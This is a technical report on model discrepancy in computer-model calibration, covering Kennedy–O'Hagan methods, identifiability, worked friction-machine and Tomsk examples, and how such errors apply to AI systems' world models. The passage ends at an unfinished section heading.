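# Model discrepancy in computer simulation and in AI systems' models of the world

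## What model discrepancy is, and where AI systems hold models of the world

Model discrepancy is the difference between how a real system behaves and what a computer model of it predicts when the model's adjustable numbers have their correct or best values. The term belongs to the statistics of scientific computing, where researchers use programs to predict the climate, groundwater flow or the spread of a radioactive release. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can have the same kind of error, because its model of the world can also leave something out. A robot that learned to walk in simulation acts on a model of its surroundings, and so does a software agent with settled expectations about the computers it works on.

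Statisticians call such a program a simulator. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, treats it as a mathematical function that turns a list of inputs into a prediction, even if the code runs to thousands of lines and takes hours to finish. The simulator takes two kinds of number. The inputs proper, x, describe the situation, such as a time, a temperature or a machine setting. The parameters, θ, stay the same across situations and usually represent properties of the system, such as the friction in a joint. Researchers often do not know the parameters, so they calibrate the simulator by adjusting them until its output fits observations of the real system. These observations are slightly off because of random instrument errors, called measurement noise.

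Write ζ(x) for what the real system does at input x, and η(x,θ) for the simulator's output. An observation z is the true value plus noise, z = ζ(x) + ε. The true value is the simulator's output plus whatever the simulator gets wrong, ζ(x) = η(x,θ) + δ(x). Together these give

z = η(x,θ) + δ(x) + ε

where δ(x) is the model discrepancy and ε the measurement noise. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, teaching notes for nuclear physicists, derives the equation in the same two steps. It goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), who also proposed a way to estimate δ(x) from data.

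Averaging many measurements taken at the same x removes almost all the noise but leaves the discrepancy δ(x) unchanged. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, trace discrepancy to features of the system that are too complicated to include, features the modellers did not know to include, mismatches of scale, and approximations in solving the equations. Many analyses still omit δ(x) and fit z = η(x,θ) + ε. According to *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a page in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, analysts who do this over-fit the parameters, place too much confidence in their predictions, and may reject a useful model.

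### A machine with friction

A toy example from a talk by the statistician Tony O'Hagan makes the trouble visible. In O'Hagan (2014), *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more at higher effort:

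ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

Physically, the parameter β is the slope of the real curve at zero effort, where nothing is lost to friction, so its true value is 0.65. Subtracting 0.65x from the real curve gives the discrepancy, δ(x) = −0.0325x² / (1 + 0.05x). It is about −0.03 at an effort of 1, −0.43 at 4 and −0.9 at 6.

The machine can also serve to tell apart three errors that look alike from outside, since in each case the prediction misses.

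Wrong parameters are the mildest kind of model error. If a frictionless machine has a true β of 0.65 and an engineer has set β to 0.5 in the model, the model's straight line still has the right shape, and a few good measurements will correct the value.

δ(x) describes the error caused by wrong structure. With β at exactly 0.65, the simulator predicts 3.9 units of work at an effort of 6, but the real machine does 3.0. No value of β removes this error at every effort, because a straight line cannot match a curve. Statisticians call the family of models y = βx misspecified. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, makes the same distinction between errors in inputs and parameters and errors in structure or solution. Incomplete science and bugs both count as structural errors.

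A changed environment produces the remaining kind of error. Suppose the bearings wear and the friction coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The machine now does 2.44 units of work at an effort of 6, but an engineer who had learned the old curve perfectly, friction included, would still predict 3.0. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) stresses that physical systems keep changing and that a fixed body of training data may never include the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults.

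The line between wrong structure and a changed environment depends on what the modeller chose to treat as an input. If a simulator includes bearing wear as an input, a worn bearing is just another value of x; otherwise, the same wear looks like a change in the world. A changed environment also differs from extrapolation, which is predicting for conditions outside the range of the data. If the engineer tests the machine only up to an effort of 4 and then runs it at 6, the engineer is extrapolating, but the real curve has not moved.

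### What calibration does to the wrong model

O'Hagan fitted the straight line to simulated observations of the machine, with no discrepancy term, over three ranges of effort and with growing amounts of data. These are the estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets. The standard error is the uncertainty in the estimate, as calculated from the fit.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
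|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The true value is 0.65, but the estimates in each column converge to a different wrong number, because each range of effort covers a different part of the curve. The real machine's efficiency, work divided by effort, falls from about 0.647 at an effort of 0.1 to 0.5 at an effort of 6. The fitted slope is an average of those efficiencies that gives the most weight to high-effort readings. The estimate of 0.656 from 31 observations at low effort is close to the true value only by luck, and with 91 observations the estimate moves back towards 0.605.

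More data reduce the standard error but not the bias. In the range from 2 to 6, the estimate lies about five standard errors below the true value of 0.65 with 11 observations, and about seventeen below with 91. An engineer who trusted the fit would consider the true value unlikely in the first case and practically impossible in the second. In O'Hagan's words, "with more data we become more sure of these wrong values". The result holds for any misspecified simulator, and the error is harder to notice in a large one. Even in this one, it takes a lot of data to see that the real curve bends.

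For prediction, the wrong value of β is often more useful than the true one. Unlimited data at efforts between 0.1 and 4 would give a slope of 0.565, which predicts 3.39 for the work at an effort of 6. The real value is 3.0. The true β of 0.65 predicts 3.9, an error more than twice as large. The fitted slope does better here because calibration has lowered β to account for part of the friction that the equation leaves out. Below an effort of about 1.4, 0.65 predicts better. Because the simulator has the wrong shape, an engineer who wants to know the machine's efficiency, perhaps to build a better one, needs 0.65, while one who wants to predict next week's output at moderate effort is better off with 0.565.

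O'Hagan's second example shows the same conflict within a single fit. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has one parameter for the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and another for the cooling. Fitting it to 91 early observations, between times 0.1 and 1, gives a heating rate of 10.57, which is close, but a peak temperature of 19.42, when the real peak is 12.17. Fitting it to 91 observations between times 0.4 and 4, which include the peak, gives a much better peak of 11.85 but a much worse heating rate of 12.77, with a standard error of only 0.19. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the simple machine at greater length in *Learning about physical parameters*, and it recurs in the literature as a test of proposed remedies.

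### Three places for an AI system's model

AI researchers use the term "world model" where statisticians would say "simulator", and they use it loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the term is applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. It notes that even a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions, can contain a model implicitly. Where the model is and who can examine it matter most when considering what happens if it is wrong.

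The model can be a hand-built simulator. Engineers write down the physics of a robot arm, with masses and friction coefficients as parameters, and train a policy in the simulator for far more hours than a real arm would last. When the policy moves to the real arm, it keeps habits that worked in simulation because of the simulator's errors. Roboticists call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. This is the closest of the three places to the statisticians' case, since the engineers can read the equations and many of the parameters have true values that someone could measure.

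An AI system's model of the world can also be a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what will follow a given action. The system plans by trying out candidate actions inside the model and comparing the predicted results before it acts. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 already combined real experience, model learning, planning and action in one loop. Engineers can't read a friction coefficient directly from such a network, but they can still run it and compare its predictions with what happens. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to track hidden facts or cause and effect.

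An AI system's beliefs about the world are hardest to inspect in a language model, where they are implicit and there is no separate component to run and compare with the world. Training on text and feedback gives the model expectations about things like file systems and office colleagues, though nobody set out to build a simulator of either. For example, it may expect that a command with "test" in its name changes nothing important. One way to study these beliefs is to train a second, small program to read facts about the world from the network's internal activations, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Researchers then alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Another method uses only the model's behaviour, and a theorem supports it.

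### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. The result also covers agents without an explicit model, however they were designed or trained.

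The environment in the theorem is a set of states, and taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state with some probability. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that these probabilities don't change over time, that at least two actions are available, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Each of its goals is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − r) times the best possible chance, where r is its failure rate.

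The extraction works like a series of bets. Suppose that a part jams with unknown probability p each time the agent presses a switch. A questioner sets an either-or goal. If the agent begins by pulling the left lever, it succeeds when the part jams at most k times in the next 100 presses; if it begins with the right lever, it succeeds when the part jams more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier branch. The questioner repeats this with larger and larger k, and at some point the agent changes from right to left. If that happens near k = 30, then p is near 0.3. Doing the same for every state and action recovers the whole model, and for a true probability P and a recovered probability P̂ the error obeys

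|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − r)) )

For an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of up to 51 steps, the bound guarantees that a transition probability of 0.5 is recovered to within about 0.105. With goals of up to 201 steps and the same failure rate, the permitted error falls to about 0.053. Relative to the true probability, the bound is looser for rare events. For the first agent and a true probability of 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.021, so a recovered model could give the event zero probability and still satisfy the bound. Unlikely transitions are often the ones that matter for avoiding accidents, but Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned them.

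The proof depends on long horizons. The same paper proves that the probabilities can't be inferred from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent is optimal. The competence condition, on the other hand, seems stricter than necessary in practice. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents mastered longer goals.

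Real environments often have hidden states, and many policies are partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases for agents with a failure rate below one half, though the recovered model is less accurate. Another result in the paper requires competence only on goals that offer two alternatives, a far smaller set. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the goals in the extension to hidden states refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent cannot see, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

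The theorem has limited implications for model discrepancy because it shows only that an agent competent in an environment has a good model of that same environment. An agent that became competent in a training simulator therefore contains a model of the simulator, which may not fit the real setting. The theorem does not address that fit because it assumes an unchanging world. Richens and colleagues also note that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because it requires knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The proof also does not establish what any particular language model contains unless someone first shows that the model meets the competence condition.

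A variant in the same paper is more directly relevant to error. Instead of assuming that the agent is competent in the real world, it assumes that the agent behaves near-optimally according to whatever model it holds. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. In principle, an evaluator could compare the recovered model with the real environment to find the differences. This variant requires the extra assumption that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it.

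### Carrying the equation over

With the three places in view, each term of the equation has a counterpart.

| Term | Simple machine | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| x | effort | the situation, together with the system's action |
| ζ(x) | work the machine really does | how the deployment environment really responds |
| η(x,θ) | βx | the response that the system's model predicts |
| θ | β | friction and mass settings in a hand-built simulator; weights in a network |
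| δ(x) | loss to friction | what the model still gets wrong with the best θ |
| ε | reading error | faulty sensors and logs, and chance variation in the environment |
| z | measured work | the recorded outcome |

Some of these fit loosely. When the environment is random, η predicts probabilities, and δ(x) becomes the gap between the predicted and real probabilities. Noise then includes the environment's randomness as well as instrument error, because the same action can have different results.

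The row for θ fits least well. The definition of discrepancy refers to correct parameters, and a neural network's weights have no correct values in the sense that β does, because no measurement of the world could show what a particular weight should be. Statisticians met a milder version of this problem long ago. mogp-emulator's *The Best Input Approach* separates inputs with a physical counterpart, such as the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), from tuning parameters, which modellers insert to stand in for a process too complex or too poorly understood to represent. For a tuning parameter, the "best" value is the one with which the simulator performs best. Goldstein and colleagues go further and allow that there may be no unique best value, in which case they would look for all the settings that match past observations acceptably well, a procedure known as history matching.

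For networks, then, "correct parameters" has to mean the best available in the model family. This definition works, but it makes the discrepancy depend on how "best" is measured and over which situations. The simple machine illustrates how much the discrepancy can change even though the machine itself stays the same. With β at its physical value, δ(x) at an effort of 6 is −0.9. If an engineer instead treats β as a tuning parameter and uses the best fit for efforts between 2 and 6, which is 0.529, δ(x) at the same point is only −0.17. At an effort of 1, it changes sign, from −0.03 to +0.09. For a network, whoever assembled the training data usually chose the situations, and may not have taken the deployment environment into account.

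Researchers in statistics, robotics and AI hold five main views about such an error. The first is that they can estimate it and add the estimate to the simulator's output. The second is that data alone cannot separate wrong parameters from a wrong model. The third is that the correction belongs inside the simulator. The fourth is that people should allow for the error when they make decisions, rather than try to remove it. The fifth is that acting on a wrong model can hide its error.

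## The view that the error can be estimated and added back

A simulator's errors usually have a pattern. If it predicts too much radioactive fallout at one point on a map, it will probably predict too much a few hundred metres away as well. Modellers can therefore measure the error at some points, estimate it at the points between them, and add the estimate to the simulator's output. Kennedy and O'Hagan built a complete statistical method on this idea in 2001. Modellers had traditionally fitted a simulator's parameters to data and then made predictions as if the fitted values were certain. The new method accounts for the uncertainty that remains after fitting and is meant to correct any error the observations reveal.

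Researchers can correct a simulator's predictions without knowing what it leaves out. An engineer who had never heard of friction could still notice that the simple machine does less work than βx at high effort, and could lower the predictions to match. This matters for large simulators, where researchers may see that the predictions are wrong long before they find out why.

### The method step by step

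The calculations need the simulator's output at thousands of parameter settings. A fast simulator can be run directly, but if one run takes hours, analysts first build a fast statistical approximation called an emulator. They run the simulator at a limited number of combinations of inputs and parameters, spread over the plausible range, and fit a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and outputs at nearby inputs are usually strongly correlated. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, explain that such an emulator provides both a best estimate and a variance, which is larger for inputs further from the completed runs.

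The next step puts another Gaussian process on the discrepancy δ(x). It serves as a prior, a statement of which error curves the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A common choice makes the covariance between the errors at two inputs x and x′

k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

The standard deviation s measures how large the errors are likely to be. The length scale ℓ determines how close two inputs must be for the error at one to be informative about the error at the other. Errors at inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length scales the correlation is 0.01.

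Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation also contains a scale factor, ρ:

ζ(x) = ρη(x,θ) + δ(x)

The factor ρ scales the simulator's entire output before the discrepancy corrects the remaining error. Sung and Tuo report in *A review on computer model calibration* that most later papers drop the factor by setting ρ to 1. In the simple machine it would be redundant, because ρβx depends only on the product of ρ and β.

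To estimate θ, the analyst subtracts the simulator's outputs for each candidate value from the observations. If the assumptions hold and the candidate is right, the residuals should look like a smooth curve plus noise. Under the Gaussian process model, they then follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix K + σ²I, where K contains the value of k for every pair of observed inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. A value of θ is more probable if its residuals are likely under that distribution and if it was plausible beforehand. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm, then draws many values of θ in proportion to their probability.

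The quantities s, ℓ, σ, ρ and the emulator's own settings also need values. In the original procedure, Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the emulator's settings from the simulator runs alone, fix them, and then use the observations of the real system to estimate the rest. Statisticians can also estimate everything jointly from all the data, but Sung and Tuo warn that this may be computationally intractable for large data sets. The sampler may also take very long to explore the possibilities, because the emulator and the discrepancy are both flexible functions. Some analysts separate the stages further by training the emulator first and then using its best estimate as if it were the simulator.

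The last step is prediction. With ρ at 1 and a discrepancy prior centred on zero, the corrected prediction at a new input x, for one value of θ, is

m(x) = η(x,θ) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

and the variance of the true value around it is

v(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here r is the list of residuals, and k(x) lists the covariances between the new input and each observed input. The correction is a weighted sum of the residuals. The variance starts at s² and shrinks near observations.

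The analyst repeats this for many sampled values of θ and pools the results. The spread of the pooled predictions reflects uncertainty about the parameters, the discrepancy and, for a slow simulator, the emulator. The original procedure fixes s, ℓ, σ and ρ at their estimated values, so the spread leaves out uncertainty about them, which can be considerable with ten or twenty observations.

### One observation, worked by hand

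The simple machine can illustrate the formulas with a calculation invented for this report, not taken from a published result. The calculation fixes β at its true value of 0.65 and uses one observation, at an effort of 4. The simulator predicts 2.600 units of work there and the real machine does 2.167, so the residual is −0.433 if the reading happens to be exact. The calculation assumes that the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length scale of 2, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05.

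With a single observation, the matrix formula reduces to a fraction of the residual:

correction at x = [ 0.25 exp( −(x − 4)² / 8 ) / (0.25 + 0.0025) ] × (−0.433)

At an effort of 3, the exponential is 0.882, the fraction is 0.874 and the correction is −0.38. The correction moves the prediction from 1.95 to 1.57, and the true value is 1.70. The same calculation at other efforts gives the following results, where the standard deviation is the method's estimate of the uncertainty in the corrected value.

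| Effort | Simulator | Correction | Corrected prediction | Standard deviation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | −0.38 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.17 | 0.05 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 3.90 | −0.26 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.50 | −0.005 | 6.50 | 0.50 | 4.33 |

Correcting the model with one reading halves the error at an effort of 3, from 0.25 to 0.12, and the true value lies well within the stated uncertainty. At an effort of 1, the correction makes the prediction worse. Friction has almost no effect there, but the Gaussian process contains no information about friction and assumes that errors at nearby efforts are similar. The large standard deviation of 0.47 does show that this prediction is uncertain.

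At an effort of 10, three length scales from the observation, the correction is almost zero, but the true error is −2.17. The standard deviation is back to its starting value of 0.5, so the true value is more than four standard deviations below the prediction. The stated uncertainty is as wrong as the prediction because it is just the analyst's original guess about how large the errors could be.

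A second exact reading, at an effort of 2, would improve the prediction at an effort of 3 to 1.65 and cut its standard deviation to 0.10. The correction at an effort of 10 would still be less than 0.01 in magnitude.

### The Tomsk release

Kennedy and O'Hagan tested the method on data from a real accident. On 6 April 1993 an explosion at the Tomsk-7 plant in Russia released radioactive material. The following September, scientists surveyed the contamination with a gamma spectrometer mounted on a helicopter (Higgins, Burge and colleagues, 2005, *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*). The test used 695 of the survey's measurements of ruthenium-106 on the ground.

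The simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a simple formula for how a cloud drifts and spreads downwind from its source and how much material it deposits on the way. Kennedy and O'Hagan calibrated two of its parameters, the amount released and the deposition velocity, which governs how quickly material settles out of the air. They gave the logarithm of each parameter a prior variance of 5, so one standard deviation for the amount released is about a factor of nine in either direction. The inputs x were distance downwind and distance from the plume's centre line, and the discrepancy had a separate length scale in each direction. They needed no emulator because the plume model runs so quickly.

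They then imitated an emergency, in which few measurements are available, by giving the method only 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the measurements and having it predict the deposition at about 670 other locations. For comparison, they made the same predictions with two simpler methods. The first fitted the plume model by least squares and applied no correction. The second interpolated between the measurements with a Gaussian process, without the plume model.

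Kennedy and O'Hagan report the root mean square error on the logarithmic scale. With 20 measurements, it was 0.76 for the fitted plume model and 0.37 for their method, which means that predictions of deposition were typically wrong by factors of about 2.1 and 1.4. With 25 measurements, the errors were 0.66 and 0.36. Interpolation alone had an error of 0.75 with 10 measurements and was still above 0.7 with 25. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had an error of about 0.4 with only 10 measurements, lower than either alternative had with 25.

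This result is the best argument for the view. The plume model predicts roughly where the cloud went but gets its detailed shape wrong, while the measurements record the detail but are too sparse to show the whole shape. Adding an estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output uses both.

Some features of the test favoured the method. Higgins and colleagues observe that a simple plume model appears to describe the Tomsk data well, so the discrepancy was moderate. The test locations also came from the same surveyed area as the measurements used for fitting. In a real emergency, the authorities would need to look beyond that area. Higgins and colleagues point out that, under European limits on contaminated food, the restricted zone around Tomsk would have extended further than the helicopter's survey.

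Their project tested several statistical techniques that might help Britain's food regulator, which has to decide very quickly where to ban the sale of food. If it draws the zone too wide, good food goes to waste. The data came from Tomsk, Chernobyl and the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, and Kennedy and O'Hagan ran the trials of their own method. Higgins and colleagues concluded that several of the techniques could be useful to the regulator, perhaps after some refinement.

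### Good predictions from bad parameters

The method's estimates of θ can be poor because, as the next section explains, it is often impossible to distinguish a wrong parameter from a wrong model using the data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model*, proved that the method's predictions are still consistent within the region that the observations cover, meaning that they converge to the true values as the observations accumulate.

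The simple machine shows why. Suppose the engineer had fixed β at the wrong value of 0.5. The simulator then predicts 2.0 at an effort of 4, so the residual is +0.167. With the same settings as before, the correction at an effort of 3 is +0.15 and the prediction is 1.65, which is closer to the truth of 1.70 than the 1.57 that came from the correct β. The correction changed sign when the parameter changed. As readings accumulate between 1 and 6, for example, the estimated discrepancy approaches ζ(x) − 0.5x when β is 0.5 and ζ(x) − 0.65x when β is 0.65, so adding the simulator's prediction back gives ζ(x) in both cases.

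Tuo and Wu first consider observations without noise, where the Gaussian process is used to reconstruct a function from samples. They then consider noisy observations and derive how fast the predictions converge. They assume a fast, deterministic simulator and inputs from a bounded region. Their covariance function comes from the Matérn family, which allows rougher curves than the squared-exponential function that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for Tomsk.

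Sung and Tuo's review gives an artificial example in which Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates the parameter poorly. The true process is a wave whose height grows slowly, and the data are 31 noisy readings. The simulator has one parameter, and no value makes the simulator match the true process exactly. The value that brings it closest to the truth on average is −0.179, but the method estimates −0.082, and a plot of the simulator at that value differs visibly from the true curve. Sung and Tuo note that the corrected prediction can still be good, because the discrepancy function compensates for the simulator's error.

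Consistency is a weaker recommendation than it may sound, because the argument works for almost any simulator, including one that always outputs zero. With enough data, the Gaussian process can reconstruct the whole of ζ(x) by itself. The theorem therefore does not show that the simulator contributes anything. The evidence that it does comes from small samples such as Tomsk, where interpolation alone did much worse. The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the bounded region or guarantee anything for a particular number of observations.

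### How statisticians judge it now

The method has become the standard starting point. The University of Bristol's listing for the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper shows 3,677 citations in Scopus. In a 2024 review, Sung and Tuo describe the method as the pioneering one for taking all sources of uncertainty into account, and list applications in nuclear physics, climatology, hydrology, epidemiology and robotics. Other statisticians have extended it to counts, yes-or-no outcomes, outputs that are whole curves or maps, and measurements whose noise varies with the input.

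Sung and Tuo find that the method predicts well but that its parameter estimates are hard to interpret. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023) reach much the same judgement in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*. Their rule of thumb is that a discrepancy model can correct a simulator's predictions, but correcting what one infers about the parameters is much harder. They recommend looking at what goes wrong and improving the simulator first. They see a discrepancy model as a tool for an analyst who has repeatedly improved a simulator and must now use it even though it is still imperfect.

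Collins and colleagues' 2026 review is more about the statistical methods than the correction itself. They report that Gaussian processes have historically been the dominant emulators for slow simulators and remain among the most widely used. Their main drawback is that the computation for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation, though approximations exist.

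### Training on invented discrepancies

Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026) are more critical of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method and propose a remedy in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*. They argue that the method does not ensure that a band labelled "90 per cent" will contain 90 per cent of future observations. The sampling is also slow, and analysts must repeat it for each new set of observations.

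Their alternative is an inverse model. A simulator turns parameters into outputs, while an inverse model is a neural network that takes outputs and returns plausible parameters. If trained only on clean simulator outputs, the network would easily go wrong on real data, which contain discrepancy. Byun and colleagues therefore add artificial errors to the training outputs, following Bhatnagar and others (2022). They run the simulator at 5,000 parameter settings, draw 30 error curves from Gaussian processes of varying size, smoothness and noise, and combine every output with every curve to get 150,000 training examples. The network learns to pick out the features of an output that still reveal the parameters under many kinds of error.

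To set the width of the prediction bands, Byun and colleagues then generate 100 new artificial observations, for which they know the right answers, and choose the narrowest bands that miss no more than about 10 per cent of the points on average. This technique, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected miss rate on the real observations stays below the target if the real observations are statistically interchangeable with the artificial ones.

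Two versions of the method, which differ in how they select the parameter values to keep, were tested on 200 artificial data sets with a target miss rate of 10 per cent. The bands from one version missed 12 per cent of points on average, and those from the other missed 7 per cent. The bands from Kennedy and O'Hagan's method contained every point, but they were about five times as wide. A band that contains every point when it should miss one in ten overstates the uncertainty, and a decision-maker who relied on it would be too cautious.

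The advantage was smaller on real data. Byun and colleagues calibrated an epidemic simulator with six unknown parameters to weekly case counts from the 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi. They scored only the 29 weeks with at least 300 cases.

| Method | Weeks missed, of 29 | Average width of band (cases) | Typical error of central prediction (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues, first version | 4 | 2,540 | 941 |
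| Byun and colleagues, second version | 4 | 3,157 | 908 |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 1 | 3,527 | 948 |

The 10 per cent target is about three weeks, so chance could produce either four misses or one. The central predictions are about equally accurate. The narrower bands are still useful for diagnosis, because their misses cluster around the peak and in the late decline, where the real outbreak fell away asymmetrically. The simulator produces nearly symmetric, bell-shaped epidemics whatever its parameters, so the misses point to a fault in its structure.

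The approach's weakness is that it depends on the invented errors. In the artificial test, the data to be predicted contained discrepancies from the same family that Byun and colleagues used to set the bands, which they say was deliberate. For the measles outbreak, the guarantee relies on the real discrepancy also belonging to that family, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify this from a single observed outbreak. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates the particular error in the data at hand, whereas the inverse model allows for many possible errors, which may not include the real one.

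### What an AI system would have to supply

To apply this view to an AI system, engineers need predictions and outcomes for the same situations. For a robot arm, they can log both the joint angles that the simulator or learned world model predicts and the angles that the sensors measure. A language model working as a software agent would have to record a prediction before each command, such as "this will delete only temporary files", so that someone could check it against the system's logs.

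The outcomes must also come from conditions like those in which the system will act, and engineers need a way to measure how similar two conditions are. At Tomsk, the measure was distance on a map. Computer systems have no obvious equivalent. Two servers might differ only in one permission setting, yet the same command could be harmless on one and destructive on the other. A correction that assumed similar errors on similar-looking servers would use results from one to make a wrong prediction about the other.

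The number of relevant inputs matters too. Ten measurements helped a lot at Tomsk because the map had only two dimensions and a decent simulator had already supplied the general shape. A software agent's situations vary in far more ways, so each recorded outcome covers a much smaller part of them. Engineers might replace the Gaussian process with a neural network, which Wilkinson and Lanyon mention as another way to model discrepancy, but Collins and colleagues caution that in many practical settings neural-network emulators do not yet estimate uncertainty as reliably as Gaussian processes do.

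A failure that has never happened leaves no residuals from which to estimate a correction. If an agent has run thousands of routine commands and none has destroyed data, its record contains only errors about routine commands. The estimated correction for the first dangerous command would be close to zero, as it was for the simple machine at an effort of 10. Following Byun and colleagues, engineers could add invented failures to the training data, but they would first have to think of the right ones.

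## The view that data alone cannot separate wrong parameters from a wrong model

The simple machine's corrected predictions were at least as good with a wrong β of 0.5 as with the true value of 0.65, so accurate predictions are not evidence that β is right. Many statisticians conclude that more data of the same kind can never provide that evidence.

### Why unlimited data fix only the sum

The proof is short. Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, take any two parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂, and give each its own discrepancy:

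δ₁(x) = ζ(x) − η(x,θ₁)

δ₂(x) = ζ(x) − η(x,θ₂)

In both cases, the simulator's output plus its discrepancy equals ζ(x) at every x. The two pairs therefore predict the same observations, including the noise, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here ζ(x) is identifiable, but θ and δ(x) are not.

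At an effort of 4, where the simple machine does 2.167 units of work, the split can fall anywhere:

| β | Simulator's output | Discrepancy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.167 | 2.167 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | +0.167 | 2.167 |
| 0.65 | 2.600 | −0.433 | 2.167 |
| 1 | 4.000 | −1.833 | 2.167 |

Even a β of zero, which would mean that the machine converts no effort into work, fits perfectly.

Xie and Xu (2018) report in *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* that H. P. Wynn and several others raised this objection in the written discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper, which introduced the method.

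A Bayesian prior on δ(x) partly answers this argument. The proof assumes that δ(x) can be any function, with none more plausible than another. Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian process prior ranks the possible discrepancies by plausibility, so some values of θ come out more probable than others. But that ranking then determines the estimate of θ. Tuo and Wu, as described by Xie and Xu, analyzed a simplified version of the method with exact readings and a flat prior on θ. They proved that as readings accumulate, the most probable θ converges to the value whose discrepancy has the smallest norm under the prior's covariance function. The norm measures how implausible a discrepancy is under the prior. With noisy readings, the estimate does not converge even to that value.

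The simple machine shows how much the prior matters. Suppose that an analyst has exact readings at every effort from 0 to 4 and uses the exponential covariance s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), which allows rougher curves than the squared-exponential function. The squared norm of a discrepancy is then

(1 / 2s²) [ δ(0)² + δ(4)² + ∫₀⁴ ( ℓ δ′(x)² + δ(x)²/ℓ ) dx ]

where δ′(x) is the slope of the discrepancy. Putting δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx into this expression and minimising over β gives the estimate. With s at 0.5, three choices of length scale give these results:

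| Length scale ℓ | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.542 | 0.072 |

A very short length scale treats the errors at different efforts as almost unrelated, so the estimate is close to ordinary least squares. A very long one treats the discrepancy as almost constant, so the estimate depends only on the overall rise from 0 to 4, which gives 2.167 / 4 = 0.542. No estimate is near 0.65. The standard deviations are already calculated for unlimited exact readings, so more measurements between 0 and 4 would not reduce them.

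Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, measured how little information correlated readings can carry. Their simulator predicts a constant, θ, whose true value is 0. They generated 200 readings with strongly correlated errors and compared the likelihood of the true value with that of a false value, 1. The natural logarithms of the two likelihoods differed by 0.93 on average, so the data were about two and a half times as probable under the true value. With 200 independent readings, the difference was about 100. By this measure, the 200 correlated readings carried slightly less information than two independent ones.

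### The experiment of 2014

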